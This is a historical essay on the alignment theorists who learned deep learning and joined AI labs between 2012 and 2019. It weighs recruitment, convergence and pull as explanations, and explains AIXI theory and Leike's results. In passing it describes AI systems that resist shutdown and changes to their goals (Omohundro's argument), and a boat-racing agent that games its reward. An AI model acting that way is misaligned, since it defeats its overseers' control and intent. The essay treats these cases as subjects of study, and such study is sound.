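# Alignment theorists who learned deep learning to work in AI labs, 2012 to 2019

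## Who moved, and what is in dispute

Technical AI safety research tries to stop AI systems from doing harm through faults in their goals, training or engineering. The large AI laboratories built their first teams for it between 2016 and 2018. Some of the people on those teams had worried about advanced AI for years before they could train a neural network. Between about 2012 and 2019 they learned deep learning, the technique behind most of that decade's progress in AI, and took posts at DeepMind in London, at OpenAI in San Francisco or in university laboratories. These few researchers came from mathematics, theoretical computer science, the mathematical theory of idealised agents and, more rarely, economics. Their careers matter because writers on AI safety disagree about where the field came from.

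### The worry and the tools

The existential-risk argument is that AI more capable than people could permanently destroy or disempower humanity if its goals are wrong. Its oldest part comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, reduce the version current by 2014 to three steps. The first is that AI progress will come in a jump and produce a goal-directed system able to dominate the rest of the world. The second is that almost any goal such a system might have would lead to catastrophe. The conclusion is that building it will lead to catastrophe unless its designers take great care.

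Most of the dispute is about the middle step. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, defended it by claiming that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so nobody should expect a clever machine to have decent aims. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that machines with very different goals would still have reason to seek the same means: staying switched on, gathering resources and resisting changes to their goals. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Telling it to stop at one million does not obviously help, because it can never be quite certain of its count and so has a reason to keep counting with ever more equipment.

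Critics have since disputed each step. Paul Christiano doubted that progress would come in a jump, since a slightly worse version usually precedes any new technology, though he did not think gradual progress would remove the danger. Ben Garfinkel objected to predicting which design people will choose from what most possible designs are like. Most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but aeroplanes fly with them shut. Burden and colleagues think the argument remains plausible despite these objections. For the history of who moved where, it matters more that certain people found the argument convincing early and acted on it.

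Alignment is the problem of making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend, especially once it is very capable. Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at DeepMind, described a failure of alignment as a case where "you get what you specified but not what you wanted" (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). OpenAI encountered a small example in a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting buoys along the course, so it circled in a lagoon where the buoys kept reappearing and never finished the race.

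The boat was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that takes actions) learns from reward to choose actions that bring more reward over time. In the simplest form, the program keeps a table with a separate value for every situation. Real problems have far too many situations for a table, so researchers estimate the values with a parameterised formula, which is called function approximation. A neural network is one such formula, with many adjustable numbers that training changes until the outputs fit. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, and deep reinforcement learning uses a deep network to choose the agent's actions or to estimate values. Theory offers few guarantees here. Leike explained in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that mathematicians can bound how long learning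 takes with a table, but with function approximation they can construct problems with only two situations in which even a simple linear formula fails. One remedy for failures like the boat's is reward modeling, which trains a model to predict how people would judge an agent's behaviour and uses its predictions as the reward.

Reliability research aims to make machine learning systems behave correctly under changed, noisy or hostile inputs, and includes robustness, verification and testing. Its best-known puzzle is the adversarial example, in which an attacker alters a photograph too slightly for anyone to see, but the classifier changes its answer. Leike told Wiblin that the attacker does not need the original network, because a picture that fools another network trained on the same data will often fool the original too.

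DeepMind's safety researchers used a scheme that separates failures like the boat's, which came from a wrong goal, from failures like the classifier's, which come from tampered inputs. "Specification" covers getting a system to do what one wants, which is roughly alignment. "Robustness" covers how the system behaves under disturbance, and "assurance" covers the testing, monitoring and verification that people use to judge how far to trust it. Most reliability research falls under robustness and assurance.

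### Two communities around 2012

In 2012 people discussed alignment mostly online and in two small institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and it later turned to the dangers of such AI. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The two institutes were linked by the blog *Overcoming Bias*, which FHI started in 2006, and the forum LessWrong, which grew out of it.

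Neither institute had been doing technical research on any scale for long. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director and that its main interest was the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a major focus only after 2010, when Bostrom's chapter on it grew too large for the book he had planned. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. MIRI was still giving up other activities. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) describes a plan to hand its courses in rational thinking to a separate organisation so that staff could concentrate on AI risk. A month later the staff spent dozens of hours arguing over strategy and called in more than a dozen mathematicians, according to the *Machine Intelligence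 Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). In December 2012 MIRI sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It set aside the proceeds for a growing research programme, according to its *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013).

The alignment side published in places that few machine learning researchers read. *Three new papers on AI risk*, a 2012 forum post, lists chapters in books on global catastrophe and the singularity, and papers for the conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability). The early entries in a chronology of the subject by Muehlhauser (2012), then at MIRI, include two works of fiction, a 1921 Czech play about murderous robots and a 1947 novelette about robots that are over-protective.

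The other side consisted of university and industry machine learning, together with an older tradition of safety engineering. Safety engineers worried about autonomous machines for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Hinchman and colleagues wrote in 2012, in a passage MIRI later quoted, that complete testing of such machines was becoming impossible because nobody could try every state and every range of inputs. This side mostly lacked any habit of asking where the technology as a whole was going. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, remark that computer science had no culture of weighing the possible harms of new technologies in its publications. Krueger told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics thought the alignment people "very fringe".

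The two communities were never completely separate. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011. But in December 2019 Leike still called them historically "somewhat disjoined".

### From 2012 to the first lab teams

- 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton publish their deep network for classifying photographs, and neural networks, a decades-old idea that faster hardware had at last made practical, spread through machine learning.
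- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the book that began as the overgrown chapter.
- February 2015: Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind report in *Nature* that one deep reinforcement learning method can reach human level on many Atari video games. An earlier version had circulated since 2013.
- 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo defeats Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. The same year Dario Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Stuart Russell founds the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
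- 2017: Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly publish *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of reward modeling.
- 2018: Leike speaks publicly as a member of DeepMind's technical AI safety team. By the end of 2019 the team has three parts, and he leads one of them.

The labs' safety teams were small at first. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an estimate from within effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good), gives DeepMind the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of them newly arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between a half and one and a half each. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest group. The estimate rests on conversations and hearsay about hiring, so the fractions are unreliable, but the order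 of magnitude is probably right. It also says that several key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI from MIRI, FHI and similar places.

### Who counts as a theorist entrant

A theorist entrant is someone who trained in a theoretical field, was worried about advanced AI before learning deep learning, and then took a post in a lab.

A career can show that the alignment side sent people into labs only if the person was worried about alignment before joining. A researcher who joined to build game-playing agents and grew concerned there is evidence about the lab. This condition is also the hardest to check, since the evidence is usually what people said years later about their own motives. Theoretical training matters because someone who proved theorems about hypothetical agents was a much less obvious hire than someone with a doctorate in machine learning, who would have been a natural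 choice whatever they believed.

The group includes only theorists who later learned deep learning, because that is the change that needs explaining. Without this condition, it would also include people who stayed theorists, such as those at MIRI, whose research programme put little emphasis on deep learning in 2014. The group is also limited to people who held a post in a lab. This separates those who could shape the labs' research from the much larger number who read the same essays, perhaps took an online course, and went on with other work. University labs also count if the work there was machine learning.

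Six people are named most often. Jan Leike went to DeepMind after a doctorate on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI is the best-known product of universal AI theory, the mathematical study of such agents, and cannot itself be computed, only reasoned about. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Tom Everitt, who joined its safety researchers, were both students of Hutter's. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, worked at OpenAI, and Jacob Hilton, a mathematician, studied reinforcement learning there from 2018. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher at OpenAI when the joint paper of 2017 appeared, is useful mainly for comparison because he did not come from theory. Not all six meet all four conditions.

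### The question in dispute

Many accounts trace AI safety to the alignment side. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the field as beginning with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and becoming a technical programme with *Concrete Problems*. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* goes further, arguing that ideas from effective altruism and the study of existential risk are foundational to the field, and that the community holding them keeps its influence because its members have dispersed through industry, universities and policy organisations. On this account, the theorists who joined AI labs would be an early part of that dispersal.

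Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, give a different account. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and saw the literature as a natural extension of older safety engineering. The largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers. The smallest of their eight categories, "undesirable behavior", contains the work on corrigibility (whether a machine will let people correct it), a classic alignment concern. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces AI safety to two roots, old fears of a technological singularity and the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure.

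Counting can't settle this dispute, because the results depend on what the researchers chose to include. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "safe", "robust" and "align" in indexed journals and proceedings but, as they acknowledge, left out the forums, so they were bound to find a lot of reliability research and little from LessWrong. The 2017 funding estimate has the opposite bias, because it covers only groups whose declared purpose was to reduce existential risk from AI and leaves out mainstream work on verification and control. *Concrete Problems* is consistent with either account. Two of its five problems, safe exploration and robustness when conditions change, would have fit within reliability research, while reward hacking, which is what the boat did, is close to Bostrom's paperclip example.

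Individual careers offer another kind of evidence, because one can ask what a person believed and could do before the lab made an offer. The question is whether the alignment side placed its own people in the labs, whether alignment and reliability researchers met because they were working on the same technical problems, or whether deep learning's success drew in theorists of every kind, whatever their motives.

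Whether the existential-risk argument drew people to the first lab safety teams affects who can claim AI safety as their field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a current disagreement over whether the term means preventing harm from AI in general or catastrophe in particular, and people on both sides appeal to history. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh fear that the focus on catastrophe drives away engineers who care about safe systems but do not accept the existential-risk argument. If that argument did bring people to the first teams, those engineers are relative newcomers to the labs' version of the subject, however old their own work is. If the teams would have formed without it, the prominence of existential risk in histories of the field owes more to who wrote them.

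## Three explanations of the move

### Recruitment

According to the recruitment explanation, people who already accepted the existential-risk argument learned machine learning to act on their worry, since labs were hiring for those skills. On this account, the labs' safety teams grew out of the alignment community.

Some people on that side recommended this course openly. In 2019 Robert Wiblin, research director of the effective altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, interviewed Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, for its podcast. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces part of the conversation. Wiblin advised people who are very good at machine learning but cannot yet get a job in safety to take an ordinary job, even one that only advances AI in general, because it leads to the cutting edge of the field. They could switch to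 alignment later. He thought the ordinary work would do little harm or good in the meantime, since it speeds up safety and everything else in proportion. Christiano said this seemed basically right. He imagined a world with twice as many people in machine learning, half of whom really cared about the long term, and called it "a good trade", though he would have preferred the newcomers to spend their time thinking about the long term directly.

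Wiblin thought some people who followed the plan would never switch, because people tend to get stuck in whatever they are doing and persuade themselves that it is useful. From the outside, those recruits would look like any other machine learning researchers, which makes the recruitment explanation harder to test. People on the alignment side also disagreed about the advice. Bensinger, commenting on the transcript he had posted, imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky replying that everyone's first thought should be "I at least won't destroy the world by my own hands". He added that he meant this as something to weigh, not as advice to refuse such jobs.

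Worried theorists could have stayed with theory, so worry alone doesn't explain why they learned deep learning. John Maxwell, another commenter on Bensinger's post, suggested a reason by analogy with computer security, where he could think of no grand theory that had been useful. If AI safety is similar, the people who worry about it need to know in detail how the algorithms work and fail. Christiano had another reason. In an interview for a project on optimism about AI, he told Bergal (2019) that he wanted aligned AI to be competitive with unaligned AI, whereas he thought MIRI was aiming for a narrower system that would not destroy the world. Christiano's aim requires being able to align whichever technique is leading, and by 2016 that was deep learning.

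All this advice dates from 2019, when most of the moves had already happened. Wiblin said that people had argued for years about the value of having worried researchers "in the room", so the idea was older than the podcast. That does not show that anyone moved because of it.

The fullest scholarly account of the alignment side supports the recruitment explanation. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and goes to work on language models at a technology company. They say real people take a path close to this one. They then examine how the community sustains itself through web forums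 and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to UC Santa Cruz's announcement of a talk by Ahmed (2025), several overlapping communities merged to pursue what they call "field-building".

However, the imaginary student is a programmer from the period of large language models who becomes worried about AI while training. A mathematician or an AIXI theorist in 2014 had much more to learn before joining a lab. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose to study one community in depth and leave out parallel ones, so their account can show that the alignment side organised itself to send people into industry, but not that reliability researchers would have left those posts empty.

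More recent writing mostly repeats this account or attacks the people in it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which would favour insiders if it extended to hiring. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, and cites Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace its ideas to a second wave of eugenics through transhumanism, effective altruism and several related movements. These critics and many of the community's members agree that the field descends from that community. But the critics trace where the ideas came from, and a researcher can work on a problem that Bostrom made famous without having been worried by his arguments.

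The same objection applies to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller match problems from *Concrete Problems* to older thought experiments, such as negative side effects to the paperclip factory. Their main finding is that 83.1 per cent of the co-authorship links they measured stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. This is weak evidence about recruitment, although it looks like direct evidence of a closed community. They count robustness as part of safety, so the people whom the recruitment and convergence explanations would separate are in the same group. The papers also date only from 2020 onwards.

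Evidence about motives bears more directly on this explanation. Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is also a large funder of AI safety. Many of today's prominent researchers also joined the field after 2019.

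### Convergence

According to the convergence explanation, making a system do what people want is the same problem at every level of capability, so people who cared about distant superintelligence and people who cared about next year's product ended up using the same methods on the same teams.

Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team for safe and robust AI, made the best case for this in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). Programmers used to write out how a program should behave. In machine learning they give it examples, which only partly specify what they want. The engineer then has to find out whether the trained system has learned what the examples were meant to teach or has only memorised them. Kohli pointed out that machine learning researchers have studied this question, under the name of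 generalisation, since the field began. He said that "Machine learning generally and the robustness problem are not different from each other", and that everyone in the field should be asking whether their system generalises.

Kohli's methods came from outside the alignment side. An ordinary test gives a neural network one input and checks the answer. Kohli's team wanted to check every input in a region, such as every slight alteration of a photograph, which would be too many to try one at a time even with all the computation in the universe. The team instead described the region by its boundaries, much as the walls, floor and ceiling of a room enclose infinitely many points, and calculated what outputs the network could produce for the whole region. If none of the possible outputs changed the label, the team had a proof that no such alteration would fool the network. Researchers in software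 verification had long used this technique, called abstract interpretation, on ordinary programs. Kohli thought networks might even be easier to analyse than programs, because they are built from a few simple kinds of operation. Deciding what to prove was harder, because engineers have to specify a property before they can verify it.

Kohli's career ran in the opposite order to those of the theorists who entered the labs. He had worked on machine learning, game theory and computer vision, had directed research at Microsoft and had written about 300 papers. He said he realised how much stress-testing mattered only after he reached DeepMind in 2017 and saw how powerful its techniques were. His work still had some connection to the alignment side, since he credited DeepMind's founders with supporting it, and one of them was Shane Legg, Hutter's former student.

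He also conceded more to the alignment side than the quotation about robustness suggests. DeepMind had two "sister teams", his own for problems in present systems and a technical AGI safety team for problems that more powerful systems would bring. The teams shared techniques, but he said that long-term safety "has some unique problems". One, he said, is that engineers can state what they want in a limited language when the domain is narrow, but nobody knows what language would be adequate for instructing a system that can take on any problem.

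The timing makes convergence a weak explanation for the early moves. Wiblin said that just two years earlier, many people had told him that short-term and long-term problems were quite different, and Kohli agreed that there had been "a gradual realization" that many are shared. Leike, who came from the alignment side, also held that AI and AI safety pose the same problems. If researchers mostly reached this view between 2017 and 2019, it can explain why the teams worked together, but it can hardly explain why theorists had joined them by 2016.

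Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer evidence that reliability research moved toward alignment. They mapped which terms occur together in their 383 papers and found four clusters, each of which they matched to older safety work: concern for people and society to aviation and medicine, safe reinforcement learning to control theory, robust classification to reliability engineering, and adversarial attacks to cybersecurity. They also found that earlier research on training safer agents mainly responded to technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, while more recent studies explicitly try to match an agent's rewards to human goals. This shift fits convergence, but it does not show whether the same researchers changed their interests or new people arrived with different ones, which would be recruitment.

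*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combines the two accounts. It traces AI safety and ethics to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, but traces alignment separately to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

### Christiano's reply to Kohli

A few weeks after Kohli's interview came out, Wiblin put Kohli's position to Christiano. Christiano had only skimmed the transcript, so he was mostly answering Wiblin's summary, as Bensinger records it. Wiblin summarized the position as three claims. The first was that alignment and robustness problems turn up everywhere in machine learning, which blurs the line between safety research and the rest. The second was that much of reliability is a matter of accurately conveying what people want, a harder version of making oneself understood by another person. The third was that DeepMind can probably fix the problems gradually as they arise.

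The summary is fair on the first two points but makes Kohli sound more sweeping than he was. In the interview, Wiblin, not Kohli, compared AI to bridge building, where no separate group of engineers works on keeping the bridge from falling down, and suggested that work on capabilities generally improves safety too. Kohli agreed. When Wiblin asked whether some capabilities research should wait for safety work to catch up, Kohli said it depended on the context. The summary also omits that he allowed for problems unique to AGI. On optimism, when Wiblin asked how confident he was in his methods, Kohli replied that a question with an obvious answer would not be a good one for DeepMind. He took some encouragement from software, where no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers now have good tools for proving that many particular programs do.

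Christiano agreed with much of this. He saw a close link between getting AI to do what people want and making it more capable. He thought people would more likely than not solve the alignment problem, and that there was a reasonable chance that everything would go well even if longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) did nothing.

But Christiano distinguished work that mainly changes when AI can do various things from work that changes the direction of its development. If every kind of AI research increased by the same small amount, the same future would arrive sooner. The average piece of AI research therefore contributes almost nothing to the direction, nearly by definition, and a person who cares about the direction has to choose projects carefully. Christiano admitted that the timing could have side effects, such as how much computing hardware exists when powerful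 systems arrive, but he expected the net effect to be small. Kohli could accept this argument about choosing projects and still think that most of the useful ones are in reliability.

Christiano's next point is a stronger challenge to convergence. He argued that the failures that make a product useless are different from those most likely to damage civilisation in the long run. Nobody will pay for a system that cannot understand its instructions, so companies have every reason to fix that fault. He regarded this communication problem, which interested Kohli, as largely one of capability. Christiano was more concerned about a very capable system that fully understands what he wants and is not trying to help him get it. People who care about the long run, he said, will lean towards problems that companies do not have to solve to make AI economically useful in the near term.

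Christiano was still enthusiastic about Kohli's methods, verification and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an opponent searches for situations where the system would fail, so that training can correct the failures. Ordinary training covers only situations that someone has already tried, and gives no protection against a catastrophic failure in a new one. An opponent helps but will not think of everything, so Christiano also wanted verification. The two men largely agreed about methods but disagreed about which problems deserved priority, and probably about the size of the risk. Christiano put the chance of losing most of the value of the future in the tens of per cent, and did not get the impression that Kohli put it that high.

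Wiblin also raised the possibility that recruitment would not matter in the long run, because everyone in machine learning might share these concerns in ten or twenty years anyway. Christiano agreed that real problems would become obvious and that researchers would want to work on them, but he thought people's beliefs about the facts were changing faster than the values implicit in the field. If everyone who really cared about the long term stayed out, the field's orientation would "persistently be different". Nobody can check that directly, because these people did not stay out, but one can check whether those who went in chose different problems from their colleagues.

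### Pull

By 2016 any ambitious theorist had reason to look at deep learning. According to the pull explanation, its results attracted theorists just as they attracted physicists and statisticians, and the theorists who worried about AI would have moved to the field even without that worry.

This explanation appears mostly in remarks about other things. Kohli recalled that when he wrote his doctoral thesis he could find perhaps 50 or 60 very relevant papers, going back to the 1970s. By 2019 the field was "growing exponentially", and a paper was already out of date when its authors presented it at a conference. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications on AI safety had also grown since 2016, and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the cause. According to the magazine Transformer, labs offered more resources, more time for research and more prestige than universities.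 Hilton told the magazine that at OpenAI he was "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side, and that people could still pursue research with no commercial application. Such a job could have attracted a mathematician who wasn't thinking about human extinction.

The pull of deep learning explains the timing of the move better than the other explanations do. The existential-risk argument and both institutes were already years old in 2012, but few alignment theorists went to work on neural networks until deep learning had begun to succeed. Worry about existential risk had been constant, so it cannot explain why the move was sudden. Deep learning's achievements also largely caused the labs' growth, which might otherwise explain the timing, since OpenAI did not exist until 2015.

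The results explain much less about where people went. A theorist drawn only by the results would have been at least as likely to join a team that built game-playing agents, and many more such posts existed. The worried theorists went to safety teams with only a handful of members. For some theorists with strong mathematics and little programming experience, though, a safety post may have been the easiest way in. If that explains their choice, the safety teams included people who had no particular worry before they applied, and their interviews and earlier papers should show it.

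### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can be compared on four points.

| | Recruitment | Convergence | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of motive and skill | Worry about advanced AI first, then machine learning as a way to act on it | Worry first for some and skill first for others, with both groups meeting over the work | Skill follows the field's successes; worried and unworried theorists move at the same time |
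| Who did the recruiting | Friends, advisers and funders from the alignment side, including those already in labs | Researchers who needed help with a technical problem | The labs' ordinary hiring |
| Where the methods came from | Alignment theory, adapted to neural networks | Both sides, including software verification and control theory | Mainstream deep learning |
| Which problems they chose | Problems of very capable systems that companies could ignore for now | Problems already visible in present systems that would grow with capability | Problems that suited the newest techniques and led to publications |

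The order of motive and skill needs the most care because theorist entrants were, by definition, worried before they learned deep learning. A list of them will therefore fit the recruitment explanation on this point, however the teams formed. A fair test would look at whole teams and count the people who arrived as Kohli did. It would also help to compare the entrants with unworried theorists of similar ability. If both groups moved to the labs in the same years and at the same rate, worry made little difference to the decision to move, although it may still have determined which team people joined.

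Affiliations are weak evidence about recruiting. Christiano was a research associate at FHI while he worked at OpenAI, as Bergal notes, and Leike held the same title while at DeepMind, according to Wiblin and Harris. This shows that both remained attached to the alignment side, but not that FHI had any part in their hiring. To establish that, one would need to know who introduced them to the lab, who paid for their training and who made the offer.

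A standard machine learning technique in a safety paper is no evidence against recruitment, because someone who learned machine learning as a means to an end would still use its methods. A method that started in alignment theory and then worked in a lab would be strong evidence for recruitment, and the obvious candidate is the method in the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

Christiano supplied a usable standard for judging a researcher's choice of problem, which is whether companies would have had to solve the problem soon anyway to sell their products. The standard has to be applied as of the date the researcher chose the problem, because work with no commercial use in 2016 could become essential to a product a few years later. A choice that came from worry would then look like ordinary product research.

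## Universal AI theorists who moved to deep reinforcement learning

Marcus Hutter, who trained as a physicist, proposed AIXI in 2000. Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, three of the people most often named as theorists who moved into deep learning, studied for their doctorates under him. They may have moved because they worried about existential risk, in which case their early work should show that concern, or because deep learning attracted them, in which case they should have changed subject when its results arrived. Leike's record is detailed enough to check both explanations.

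### How AIXI works

Hutter imagined an agent that interacts with its surroundings in turns. In each turn it chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Most theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything the agent needs, as a chessboard does. AIXI doesn't assume this and uses the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. It may also be unable to recover from some of its mistakes.

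If the agent knew how its surroundings would respond, it could calculate the best action. It would list every possible sequence of actions and responses up to the last turn, then work backwards from the end, averaging over the responses and taking the maximum over its own actions. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, regarded this part as unremarkable, since it is ordinary decision theory. The hard part is that the agent does not know how its surroundings will respond.

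AIXI deals with this by considering every computer program that could be producing what it observes. Ray Solomonoff had published the idea in 1964 as a way to predict sequences. If a universal machine, which can run any program, reads random bits from coin tosses, the chance that they spell out one particular program is 2 to the minus its length in bits. A ten-bit program therefore gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program about one-millionth. These weights are the Solomonoff prior, the agent's beliefs before it has observed anything. They favour simple explanations without excluding complicated ones. After each turn the agent discards the programs whose output disagrees with what happened and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

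Suppose only two programs survive, one of ten bits and one of twelve. The shorter has four times the weight, so the agent gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. Under the shorter program, going left earns a reward of 0.5 and going right earns nothing. Under the longer one, going right earns 1 and going left earns nothing. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for going left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for going right, so the agent goes left.

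AIXI makes this comparison over infinitely many programs and all its remaining turns. The rule fits on one line, as Hutter remarked in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). For turn *k* of a lifetime of *m* turns it is:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. *U* is the universal machine, *q* a program and ℓ(*q*) its length. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that respond to the actions *a* with exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. The bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima to its left are the planning step, and the "arg max" picks the action that begins the best plan. Leike compared this to AlphaGo's search through possible continuations of a game, although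 AIXI's search is exhaustive.

No computer can carry out the calculation. It would have to run infinitely many programs at once, which, as Leike told the Future of Life Institute, "is not going to go too well". Some of those programs will run forever without producing their next output, and no general procedure can identify them. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have produced their output so far, but it can't calculate how much weight the rest will add. When two actions are almost equally good, it may never be able to determine which is better.

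Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that an endless calculation would eventually settle on the right answer, though no one could tell when it had. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version allowed to fall short of the best by some small margin is. Hutter had also designed a cut-down agent, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps. Its computing time grows as *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>, so each extra bit doubles the work. Leike noted that AIXI*tl* does not converge to AIXI as *t* and *l* increase.

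The rule takes the rewards as given. Hutter expected that people would eventually supply them, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He left open how people would express what they want as a number, and what would stop a capable agent from taking control of that number. These two questions are close to the alignment problem, so a student of AIXI could run into it without having read Bostrom.

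### What Leike proved

In 2003 Hutter thought there were strong arguments that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Much of Leike's doctoral work, some of it with Hutter, undermined that claim.

The problem is the choice of universal machine, which determines which programs are short. This choice hardly matters for prediction, because changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant and so adds only a limited number of wrong predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no similar guarantee. A predictor receives the same data whatever it expects, so the data correct a bad prior, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior discourages an action, the agent never tries it and never learns that the prior was wrong.

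Their most vivid example is the "dogmatic prior", which can make an agent follow any computable policy, however foolish. Leike and Hutter constructed a valid universal prior that gives far more weight to one environment than to the ordinary mixture of programs. This environment looks normal while the agent follows the policy but sends it to "hell", with zero reward forever, as soon as it deviates. If the ratio is 10 to 1, the expected reward for deviating is at most 1/11 of the maximum, or about 0.09, because the agent gets reward only if it isn't in the environment with hell. It therefore follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.1 of the maximum from doing so. The two possibilities look identical while it follows the policy, so its observations never change the ratio.

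A second construction, the "indifference prior", scrambles the connection between actions and results so that all actions look equally good for the agent's whole life. Leike and Hutter conceded that the machine behind it is unnatural, since it has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. But they could not simply exclude such machines, because there is no agreed definition of a natural one.

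These results also apply to Legg and Hutter's well-known 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter measured this ability by average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the same universal Turing machine defines both the agent and the test. Leike and Hutter showed that with different machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum while any computable behaviour scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that in the class of all computable environments this is true of every agent, so it doesn't set AIXI apart.

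Leike's main positive result, proved with Tor Lattimore, Laurent Orseau and Hutter, was that an agent using Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its expected reward and that of the best possible agent from the same point shrinks to zero. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again, rather than averaging over all the environments it considers possible. Under a dogmatic prior, it will sooner or later pick an environment without a hell and test the threat.

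The words "from the same point" weaken this guarantee a good deal. If the agent tests the threat and the hell is real, even the best possible agent would earn nothing from there on, so the trapped agent counts as optimal. The guarantee is therefore too weak for anyone worried about irreversible catastrophe. Leike could limit the total reward lost along the way only by also assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The theorem also doesn't show how long learning takes. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that in such a general setting, asymptotic convergence "is all you can do".

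The third result came from work with MIRI. AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but it is not computable itself, so it cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. Game theorists had met a similar difficulty. Players who update their beliefs about one another will learn to predict each other if each initially gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The problem is finding a large class of behaviours that also contains the best responses to that class. Hutter had listed this problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), and earlier solutions covered only small classes.

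Leike solved it with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, using a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the device. This would normally lead to a contradiction, because a program could use the device to predict its own action and then do the opposite. The reflective oracle avoids this by giving random answers in such cases. Leike used it to show that several Thompson-sampling agents in an unknown computable world come close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could gain much by changing its behaviour alone. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, both end up playing heads about half the time. Leike cautioned that the agents need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant betrayal is also an equilibrium.

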